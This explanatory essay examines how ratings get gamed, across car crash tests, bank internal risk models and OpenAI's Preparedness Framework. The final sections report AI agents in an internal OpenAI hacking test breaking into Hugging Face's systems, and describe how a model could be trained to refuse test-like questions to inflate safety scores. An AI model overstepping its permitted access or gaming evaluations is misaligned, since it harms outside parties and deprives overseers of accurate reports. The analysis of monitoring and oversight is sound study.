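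The minimums are slightly flexible. Within the first three stages, a car can use up to five surplus points from one stage to make up a shortfall in the next. Euro NCAP introduced this rule mainly to make the rating more stable mathematically. The Nissan Leaf probably got its four stars through such a transfer. It scored 58% for Crash Avoidance, below the 60% required for four stars, but had points to spare in Crash Protection at 78%. For a fifth star, it would need at least 65% for Crash Avoidance even with the largest permitted transfer. ecomento attributes the Leaf's result partly to the lack of standard front corner radars and to the central airbag being optional. Making the airbag standard might improve the Crash Protection score, but it wouldn't add a star by itself.

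The older scheme also had minimum scores in four areas, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. The new version reorganises those areas around the stages of a crash and adds checks on public roads. The law already requires speed assistance in new European models, but Euro NCAP now uses these road checks to test whether the car identifies the speed limit correctly, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The BMW X5 did so in 91% of cases on drives through Spain, Italy and France. A manufacturer would find it much harder to prepare a car for three countries' road signs than for a few signs on a test track.

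Euro NCAP acknowledges that combining many tests can have unintended consequences, and it has added conditions to prevent some of them. A car that meets every five-star minimum still gets only four stars if the result for a dummy's head or chest, for example, is in the worst category. Manufacturers also can't rely on automatic braking alone to protect pedestrians. A car gets none of the 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it scores at least 10 of the 20 points for how gently its front end strikes people.

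Some points are much easier to earn than others. Rescue sheets, which show emergency crews how a car is built, are worth 35 of the 100 points for Post-Crash Safety. They can be useful, but a manufacturer can improve them without changing the car. Because this stage has its own minimum and its points don't count toward the other stages, good rescue sheets can't make up for a weak structure.

### The small overlap test

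By 2012 almost every new American car did well in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. IIHS then looked at frontal crashes that had killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings. In about a quarter of them, only a front corner of the car had taken the impact, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS therefore added a test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only 25% of its width, on the driver's side. The impact largely misses the car's main front structure, so the compartment around the driver has to absorb much more of the force. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. At first, only about 10% of cars were rated good in the new test, while 40% were rated poor.

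Manufacturers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, as IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports. But the test covered only the driver's side. When IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger side instead, only one did well enough for a good rating:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) |
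| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The crash crushed the RAV4's compartment up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies this kind of intrusion as the main reason for the different ratings. With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also crumpled much more on the passenger's side.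 IIHS thinks their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side, which would not be visible.

Some of the differences have other explanations. The steering and pedal supports can brace the driver's side, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. The tests also don't show that passengers were worse off than before, because they didn't include older models.

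When IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did well. Manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in countries that drive on the left run this test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS ran the 25% test, and only on the left. The RAV4 was therefore strong on both sides in the 40% test but only on the left in the 25% test. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, since drivers were better protected but the driver's rating had become a poor guide to the passenger's safety.

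In 2017 IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating. To earn its top safety award in 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable rating on that side (FenderBender, 2018). The first midsize cars tested had no serious structural weakness on the passenger side, and IIHS engineers thought the most urgent need was better airbags and seat belts (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). Small SUVs were catching up by April 2018, when five of the seven in one round of tests earned a good rating (*IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test*, 2018). By 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. The institute merged the two tests into a single rating in 2024 (IIHS, 2026).

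Something similar happened with side crashes. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* describes 20 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the original test but varied widely in a more severe one. The old rating could no longer help anyone choose between these SUVs. This doesn't prove that the makers deliberately stopped at the old standard, because a harder test will usually separate cars that an easier one can't.

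### Ratings and deaths on the road

Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared the original side ratings with American crashes from 2000 to 2009. Every vehicle in the study had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so differences in death rates had to come from something else. The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight:

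| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Risk compared with poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | – |

When Teoh and Lund put all the sub-scores into one model, only the score for the vehicle's structure significantly predicted deaths. Yet the rating gives a car 10 penalty points for a poor structure and 20 for a poor result for the dummy's torso. A manufacturer that wanted to save lives might therefore put more work into the structure than the penalty points suggest. However, the sub-scores overlap, because a door that caves in less also hits the dummy less hard.

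The 70% figure may overstate the benefit of better design. Deaths per registered vehicle in rear crashes were 65% lower in good-rated vehicles than in poor-rated ones, almost the same as the 68% difference for occupants on the struck side in side crashes. Teoh and Lund suggest that a stronger compartment helps in many kinds of crash. But good-rated vehicles might also have been newer, had better brakes and stability systems, or attracted more careful drivers. Counting deaths per crash, as the table does, removes differences in how often vehicles crash, but not in how severe the crashes are. Teoh and Lund adjusted for age and sex, which only partly capture how recklessly someone drives, but not for model year.

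In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found a much smaller effect for the driver-side small overlap test. With similar controls, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% was not statistically significant. Moving from acceptable to good therefore made almost no difference to deaths. But the study had to include all frontal crashes, because the federal databases don't identify small overlap crashes. If small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the redesigns help only in those crashes, a 12% reduction overall means that deaths in them fell by about half. No regulator had required the redesigns, so this is reasonable evidence that a published rating can prevent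 deaths without acting as a gate.

Weight complicates any comparison on the road. Hitting a fixed barrier is like hitting a car of the same weight, so a heavy car gets no advantage in the test, but it does when it hits a lighter one. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, dealt with this by studying pairs of cars that had hit each other in Sweden. For each star level they calculated:

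relative risk = injured drivers in the rated cars / injured drivers in the cars they hit

Because both drivers were in the same crash, this controls for much of the variation in severity. For serious and fatal injuries, the ratio was 127/208 = 0.61 for three-star cars and 135/146 = 0.92 for two-star cars, a difference of 34%. But the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier, and Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changes the risk by 7%. After they removed the effect of weight, the ratios were 0.75 and 0.89, a difference of 16%. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from the cars' weight rather than from what Euro NCAP had tested. They found no clear difference for minor injuries.

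Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety*, later used police reports of 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden. The risk of death was 40% (±16 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower. They also found large improvements between older and newer models, so general progress could explain some of the gap if the five-star cars were newer.

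Other evidence is less favourable. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that vehicles that did better in IIHS's original frontal test tended to have lower death rates, but not in every group of vehicles. Some smaller studies have found no significant link between Euro NCAP's scores for particular parts of the body and actual injuries. Critics of the US government's frontal test argue that manufacturers have spent decades tuning seat belts and airbags for one severe kind of crash, with little benefit to belted drivers.

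IIHS has also tried to estimate the total effect of its programme. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, asked how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed where it was when each test began. For a year with F deaths, they calculated:

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

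E is the reduction in the death rate for good-rated vehicles compared with all others, G is the share of vehicles with a good rating that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. If good-rated vehicles have a 20% lower death rate and their share has risen from 10% to 90%, a year with 1,000 deaths would have had about 1,195 if the share had stayed at 10%. Adding up all the tests and years gave 48,352 lives saved from 1999 to 2024.

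That total is much less certain than it looks. Schumacher and colleagues work for the organisation they were evaluating, and they did not adjust for drivers' age or vehicles' weight. They did separate belted from unbelted people, because belt use was lower in worse-rated vehicles. They also tried to exclude the effects of some new safety equipment, but federal rules and other tests may still have caused part of the improvement. The passenger-side small overlap test accounts for only 185 of the lives, which is unsurprising because the test is recent and the passenger seat is often empty.

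Crash records can show whether a rating works and where it is failing. IIHS developed the 2012 test after investigating how people were still being hurt in cars with good ratings. The gap on the passenger's side would have been harder to find from crash records, because they include fewer passengers than drivers and have no marker for small overlap crashes. IIHS found it by running crash tests on the passenger's side, which its published test had left out.

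## Bank capital rules built on banks' own risk estimates

Unlike crash testers, who measure a car's protection themselves, bank supervisors often rely on a bank's own estimates of how risky its loans are to help determine how much capital it must have. Capital is money from the bank's shareholders, including profits the bank has kept, rather than money it has borrowed. A bank that funds €100 of loans with €92 of deposits and €8 of capital can lose up to €8 and still repay its depositors. Shareholders earn more per euro invested when they invest less, so banks usually want less capital than regulators think is safe.

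### Risk-weighted assets

The rules come from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors whose recommendations take effect once countries write them into law. A bank multiplies each loan or other asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its *risk-weighted assets*. Its capital must be at least 8% of that total, before extra buffers. A €10 million loan with a weight of 100% needs €800,000 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needs €400,000. This is a gating rating because supervisors can stop a bank from paying dividends if it falls short, and can eventually close it.

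Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, regulators chose the weights, and nearly all loans to companies had a weight of 100%. The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, kept a similar *standard approach* but also allowed an *internal ratings-based approach*. Under this approach, according to the Basel Committee, banks with their supervisor's approval may use their own estimates of up to four inputs:

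- probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year
- loss given default (LGD), the share of the money the bank would then lose
- exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower would owe at that point
- effective maturity (M), roughly how many years the loan has left

In the "foundation" version banks estimate only the PD, and regulators supply standard values for most of the rest. In the "advanced" version banks estimate all four.

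### The formula and one loan

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter sets out how to combine the inputs. For a loan to a large company that isn't in default, the calculation is:

R = 0.12 × (1 + e^(−50 × PD))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

(The first line leaves out a term too small to matter.) N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R describes how strongly borrowers' finances move together. The expression N(…) turns the average chance of default into the chance of default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the PD because banks cover expected losses separately. The last factor raises the requirement for longer loans. K is the capital needed per euro lent, and multiplying it by 12.5 cancels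 out the 8%.

For example, a bank might make an unsecured €10 million loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. If it puts the PD at 1%, the chance of default in the very bad year is 14.0%. Subtracting the 1% PD and multiplying by the 45% LGD gives 5.86%, and the maturity factor of 1.26 raises this to 7.39% of the loan, or €738,500 of capital.

Now suppose the bank changes its model and the PD comes out at 0.5%. The borrower still has the same debts, customers and managers, but the required capital falls to €556,900. This frees €181,600, enough capital for the bank to lend another €3.3 million to similar companies.

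Halving the PD doesn't halve the capital, and the size of the saving depends on where the bank starts:

| Change in estimated PD | Capital before | Capital after | Reduction | Saving per 0.01 percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% to 1% | €918,800 | €738,500 | 20% | €1,800 |
| 1% to 0.5% | €738,500 | €556,900 | 25% | €3,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | €237,200 | €157,200 | 34% | €16,000 |

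Small changes in estimated default risk affect required capital most for the safest borrowers. Those estimates are also the hardest to check because defaults are so rare. A bank with 1,000 borrowers that each have a 0.05% chance of default a year should see, on average, one default every two years.

### The case for internal models

Flat weights have a serious fault too. If every company loan needs 8% capital, a bank can lend to a riskier company at a higher interest rate without adding capital. Under the formula, a €10 million loan with a PD of 2% needs almost four times as much capital as one with a PD of 0.1%. The inputs are good targets in this respect, because a bank that wants to reduce its requirement can choose safer borrowers, take collateral or make shorter loans, all of which tend to reduce its losses.

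The rules also reward banks for learning to measure risk. Regulators set the formula so that capital requirements would be slightly lower on average than under the standard approach, to compensate banks for the cost of building their models. In Germany, a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it.

The rules partly worked. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that models already approved for setting capital were better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks, and the increase was larger for borrowers with a low estimated probability of default (PD), as regulators had hoped. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate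 every borrower's PD.

### What happened in Germany

Behn and colleagues could test for this because each German bank switched its loans one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models for each one, over up to five years. During the transition, a bank therefore had some loans whose estimated PD determined its capital and others whose estimated PD didn't, and it reported estimates for both.

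The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal ratings, and they made about half of the loans. These are the averages for those 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Loans still under the standard approach | Loans under internal ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
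| Risk weight from the formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks' PD estimates were too low in every year of the study when they affected capital, but slightly too high when they didn't. The recession can't easily explain this difference, since the same banks made both sets of estimates in the same years.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so the authors also compared estimates for the same company. Suppose a company borrows from two banks, and only one of them has moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks are estimating the same thing, because a company that defaults on one loan is normally treated as in default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the PDs that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise required capital from 5.19% of an unsecured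 loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%. (These figures include a 6% addition that Basel II made to the formula's result.)

The bias was largest where it saved the most capital. The authors sorted the loans under internal ratings into four equal groups by reported PD:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate divided by reported PD | Capital per €100, using reported PDs | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
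| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest mistakes would produce only some of this pattern. Sorting loans by estimated PD puts many of the underestimates in the lowest group, but it should also put overestimates in the highest group, and the PDs there were too low as well. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower PDs for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. The study's rough estimate is that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

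A loan's PD did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new approach, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered their estimates for existing loans. The bias was greater for new loans. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have become less inclined to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers. If so, a supervisor could inspect the model's equations and find nothing wrong, because the problem would be in the data the bank entered.

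A more innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic view of a company tends to offer it the best terms and win its business. New loans would then have PDs that were too low even if nobody had tried to reduce capital. The authors doubt that this fully explains the low PDs, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans with lower reported PDs, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the rest, since the authors had to infer them from repayments and company accounts and could do so for only a small share of the loans. The authors don't accuse the banks of fraud or claim that the reform did more harm than good overall. Under either explanation, the capital requirement fell without an equal fall in risk.

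Letting banks estimate more of the inputs seems to have made risk weights even less accurate. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the foundation version.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Banks also use their own models to measure trading risk. *Value at risk* is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. The figure JPMorgan Chase reported to investors used a 95% confidence level, so the bank expected to lose more than that on 12 or 13 trading days a year. It also set internal limits on the figure for each business and for the whole bank.

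The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting. In December 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets so that the bank would need less capital. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million to $516 million. In *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators, Senator Carl Levin writes that the head of the office then asked whether the traders could reduce risk-weighted assets without a "fire sale".

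The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes a manager's plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Changing models would account for $7 billion of the cut, and shrinking the portfolio for only $2 billion. The traders also started buying contracts meant to offset the ones they already had.

In January 2012 these purchases pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and managers temporarily raised the limit to $105 million. The office was already working on a new value-at-risk model. An analyst who had never designed one built it at the request of the executive who oversaw the traders. On 27 January a risk manager wrote that he expected the new model to be approved within days and to end the problems with the limit. The new model took effect for that day's figures and reduced value at risk from $132 million to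 $66 million for the same portfolio.

A committee could have lowered the limit to match, and someone recommended $70 million, but the limit did not change. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the office's value at risk was $68 million under the new model, almost the same as in January, but it would have been $192 million under the old one. The bank withdrew the new model in May, after finding that it relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

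The case for replacing the old model was reasonable. The analyst told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that losses had not exceeded the bank's 95% figure on any day in the previous year, which suggests that the figure was too high. But that evidence came from earlier market conditions, and the portfolio had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. The case for a better model also doesn't explain why the bank had to approve this one during a breach.

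The subcommittee's staff concluded that the traders couldn't have tripled the portfolio without the new model. This is plausible but not certain, because the office also broke its other risk limits that winter and kept trading. In April it exceeded one of those limits by more than 1,000%.

Another of the bank's models gave a much better warning. At the end of February it estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions, and a senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". The estimate was close to the actual loss partly by luck, since it was a worst case and not a forecast. But it had risen more than 300% in under seven weeks as the traders bought more contracts, so it did reflect the added risk. The bank's central research team, which had built the model, defended the result. The office's analyst then proposed sorting contracts between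 two capital formulas in whatever way gave the lowest total capital requirement. The bank let him do this once for the existing portfolio and then for each new trade.

Levin concluded from the case that capital rules strongly influence what banks do, and that regulators should give banks less freedom over their risk models. The concern about this freedom also applies to AI developers that rate their own systems.

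### Approval and backtesting

Supervisors have to approve a bank's models before it can use them to calculate its capital requirements. This makes it harder for a bank to switch quickly to a convenient model, but the German models that underestimated defaults had all been approved. Supervisors reviewed them one at a time, with less data than the researchers later had, and couldn't see the interest rates. In JPMorgan's case, the bank's own reviewers approved the model before anyone had fixed the problems they had found. The main US bank regulator received copies of emails about the change and asked no questions. When the inputs are a target, approval protects them only if supervisors have the time and information to challenge them. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that included more than 200 on-site examinations.

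*Backtesting* means comparing a model's estimates with what later happened. It is the most direct way to make the inputs useful, because a bank can't keep reporting a low PD if too many borrowers default. It works well for value at risk, which gives a new estimate to check every trading day. JPMorgan did little backtesting of the new model, however, because the office lacked the data.

Comparing reported PDs with actual defaults works less well for safe loans. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.1% for 1,000 borrowers and the true figure is 0.2%. The reported PD implies one default a year, but the bank will have two on average. A supervisor who objects only to results that would have less than a 5% chance if the bank were right has to wait for a year with at least four defaults. The chance of that in any year is only about one in seven. If the bank instead reports 2% when the truth is 4%, the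 same test will catch the error almost every time. These figures assume that borrowers default independently. Defaults actually cluster in recessions, so a bank can more easily blame a bad result on the economy.

### Floors and the leverage ratio

Regulators have also limited how far banks' estimates can reduce their capital requirements. An *input floor* sets a minimum for an estimate. In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed to raise the minimum PD for company loans from 0.03% to 0.05%, which lifts the smallest possible requirement for the €10 million loan from €115,500 to €157,200. Once an estimate reaches the floor, a bank gains nothing by lowering it further, whether or not the borrower has become safer. But this floor would have done little to correct the German bias. In the group with the lowest PDs, the average reported PD was 0.06%, already above the new minimum, while 0.53%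 of the borrowers defaulted.

Some countries set a minimum risk weight instead. British banks must use at least 10% for home loans that aren't in default, whatever their models produce, according to OpenAfterHours' *Framework Comparison*, the documentation for a software project. A bank at that minimum can't reduce its capital requirement by changing any of the inputs.

The *output floor* applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give, however low its models' results are. Suppose a bank has ten €10 million loans to companies, all with a standard weight of 100%. The floor requires at least €5.8 million of capital. If every borrower has a PD of 0.1%, the formula alone would require only €2.4 million, so the floor sets the requirement. The requirement then gives the bank no reason to understate its PDs, but also no reason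 to choose safe borrowers. If the bank replaced them all with companies five times as likely to default, the formula would give €5.6 million, and the bank would still need €5.8 million.

A bank above the floor can still reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimates, so it has the same incentive to do so as before. In the German data, the average risk weight under internal ratings was about 80% of the average under the standard approach. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different loans, but it suggests that a bank could underestimate its risk considerably without reaching the floor.

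The *leverage ratio* ignores risk weights. The Basel minimum is 3% of a bank's total exposures, using a narrower definition of capital, so the €10 million loan needs at least €300,000 however safe the borrower is. The calculation doesn't use a PD, so a bank can't reduce the requirement by arguing for a lower one. On its own, the ratio would have the same fault as flat weights, but worse, because a government bond and a risky company loan of the same size would need the same capital. It is more useful as a second requirement that limits the damage when the risk estimates are badly wrong.

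Countries have adopted these limits at different speeds. The leverage ratio has been binding in the EU since June 2021. The EU's 2024 banking law set the output floor at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030. In 2026, a European bank's models can still reduce its total by up to 45%. Until the end of 2032, banks may also calculate the floor using a weight of 65% instead of 100% for a company without a credit rating, if they estimate its PD at no more than 0.5%. The floor was meant to restrain banks' own estimates, but this concession makes it depend partly on them and gives banks a new reason to prefer an estimate of 0.5% to one of 0.6%.

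Britain's regulator announced in January 2025 that it would delay its version of the reforms until January 2027. The United States already had a stricter output floor. Under a law passed in 2010, large American banks that use internal models must also meet the requirements calculated with standard weights, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, but after strong opposition from the banks, the Federal Reserve said in September 2024 that it would revise the plan.

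## OpenAI's capability levels and deployment rules

OpenAI wrote the rules for when it may release a model, supplies most of the evidence and makes the final decision. By contrast, a bank that supplies its own risk estimates answers to a supervisor, who sets the formula and can reject the bank's risk model. OpenAI's rules, called the Preparedness Framework, cover only extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or very large cyberattacks. The framework is a gating rating, and since 2023 OpenAI has changed both what it rates and what a model needs to pass.

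### Scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once before mitigation and once after. For the first rating, testers would look for the worst the model could do, using tailored prompts and versions trained for misuse. For the second, they would run the same tests on the model with its safety measures in place.

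OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. This was a worst-input rule, because a score above the limit in any one category was enough to block a model. Both limits still applied in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated them in an update on its voluntary commitments.

A team could tell fairly clearly from the two scores what to work on. If a model was rated high for cybersecurity both before and after mitigation, the team could lower the pre-mitigation score only by making the model worse at hacking, and probably at ordinary programming too. So the team would accept the capability and work on the safeguards. OpenAI also used the pre-mitigation score to decide how well to guard the model against theft. Good mitigations couldn't justify weaker security, because a thief might be able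 to remove them.

The weakness was that OpenAI planned to measure the second score by repeating the tests, which can't detect the benefit of restricting a model to trusted parties. OpenAI had said that such a restriction could be an effective mitigation. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and training it to refuse cuts this to 5. Checking customers' identities instead would leave the result at 60, even if it prevented more attacks, because the test doesn't depend on who the customers are. A team that wanted a better score would choose refusals, and could improve its score by training the model to refuse questions like those in the test. When the framework came out, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework relied on OpenAI "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

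OpenAI did plan some protection against this. Testers would attack the mitigated model as hard as they could, and independent auditors would check the scores and the mitigations. OpenAI also called its thresholds speculative.

### The 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has only two capability levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented kind of route. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

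OpenAI said it had dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational part. The old deployment rule used "medium" only to mean "not high", so losing the labels mattered little. More importantly, OpenAI stopped giving the safeguarded model its own level. It called the practice of repeating capability tests on that model "flawed".

OpenAI's staff now write two reports. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do when it rarely refuses. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the residual risk. Anthropic's policy already had a similar pair of reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it.

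For a team looking for something to improve, the new reports are more useful than the old second score. They allow for three kinds of safeguard against malicious users, each with its own evidence:

| Safeguard | Example of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The model refuses and is hard to trick | How often testers succeed with given resources |
| Monitors catch misuse in time | The share of harmful uses that monitors detect |
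| Only trusted people get access | Close monitoring for abuse as access widens |

Identity checks now count as a safeguard, and the team can test each safeguard separately. The framework also covers harm that a misaligned model might cause by itself, which the 2023 version barely mentioned. OpenAI now supports the rating with a set of claims. For harm from misalignment, it can claim, for instance, that the model follows instructions reliably, that people or other models would catch a harmful action, or that the system gives the model no means of carrying one out.

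However, the team no longer has a published target. In 2023 it could read the definition of "medium" and try to bring the model down to that level. Now OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't give the values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from AI Lab Watch, calls the High standard "super vague" because "sufficiently minimize" the risk could describe the right standard for any dangerous model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The requirements do cover more than before, but outsiders have less to check them against.

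Outside checks also weakened. The 2023 version said independent auditors will audit the scores. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI brings in third parties if it thinks a deployment warrants them and good testing is available. OpenAI also lowered the priority of the yearly safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming.

A model's rating can change when the thresholds change, even if the model stays the same. In 2023, a model could be rated Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold that a model can reach sooner. But OpenAI also moved persuasion risk out of the framework and into its usage policies, so no level of persuasive ability can now block a release under the framework.

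The clause on rivals allows something similar. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One reasonable argument for it is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another model. But suppose a rival's model makes 100 attacks a year possible, and weaker safeguards would raise the number from OpenAI's model from 2 to 6. The total would rise by only about 4%, which might not count as meaningful, so OpenAI's model could pass the gate even though the harm from it would triple.

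### The first High ratings

OpenAI first treated a release as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

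In both cases OpenAI kept the capability and added safeguards. Rating a model High as a precaution also gives a developer more reason to test, because the developer then needs good evidence that the model is below High to avoid the extra safeguards. If models counted as safe until someone proved otherwise, a developer would benefit from testing less thoroughly.

### A break-in before deployment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test didn't involve a release, so a check required only before release couldn't have prevented the break-in. The 2025 framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges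 that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them where the harm occurred. A good Safeguards Report for the public product would have given no warning, because it rates only that use of the model and the break-in happened in a different one.

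### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the night before. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

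Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In practice, it did not halt development completely. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also set new requirements for isolating models from the internet and monitoring them, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they complied.

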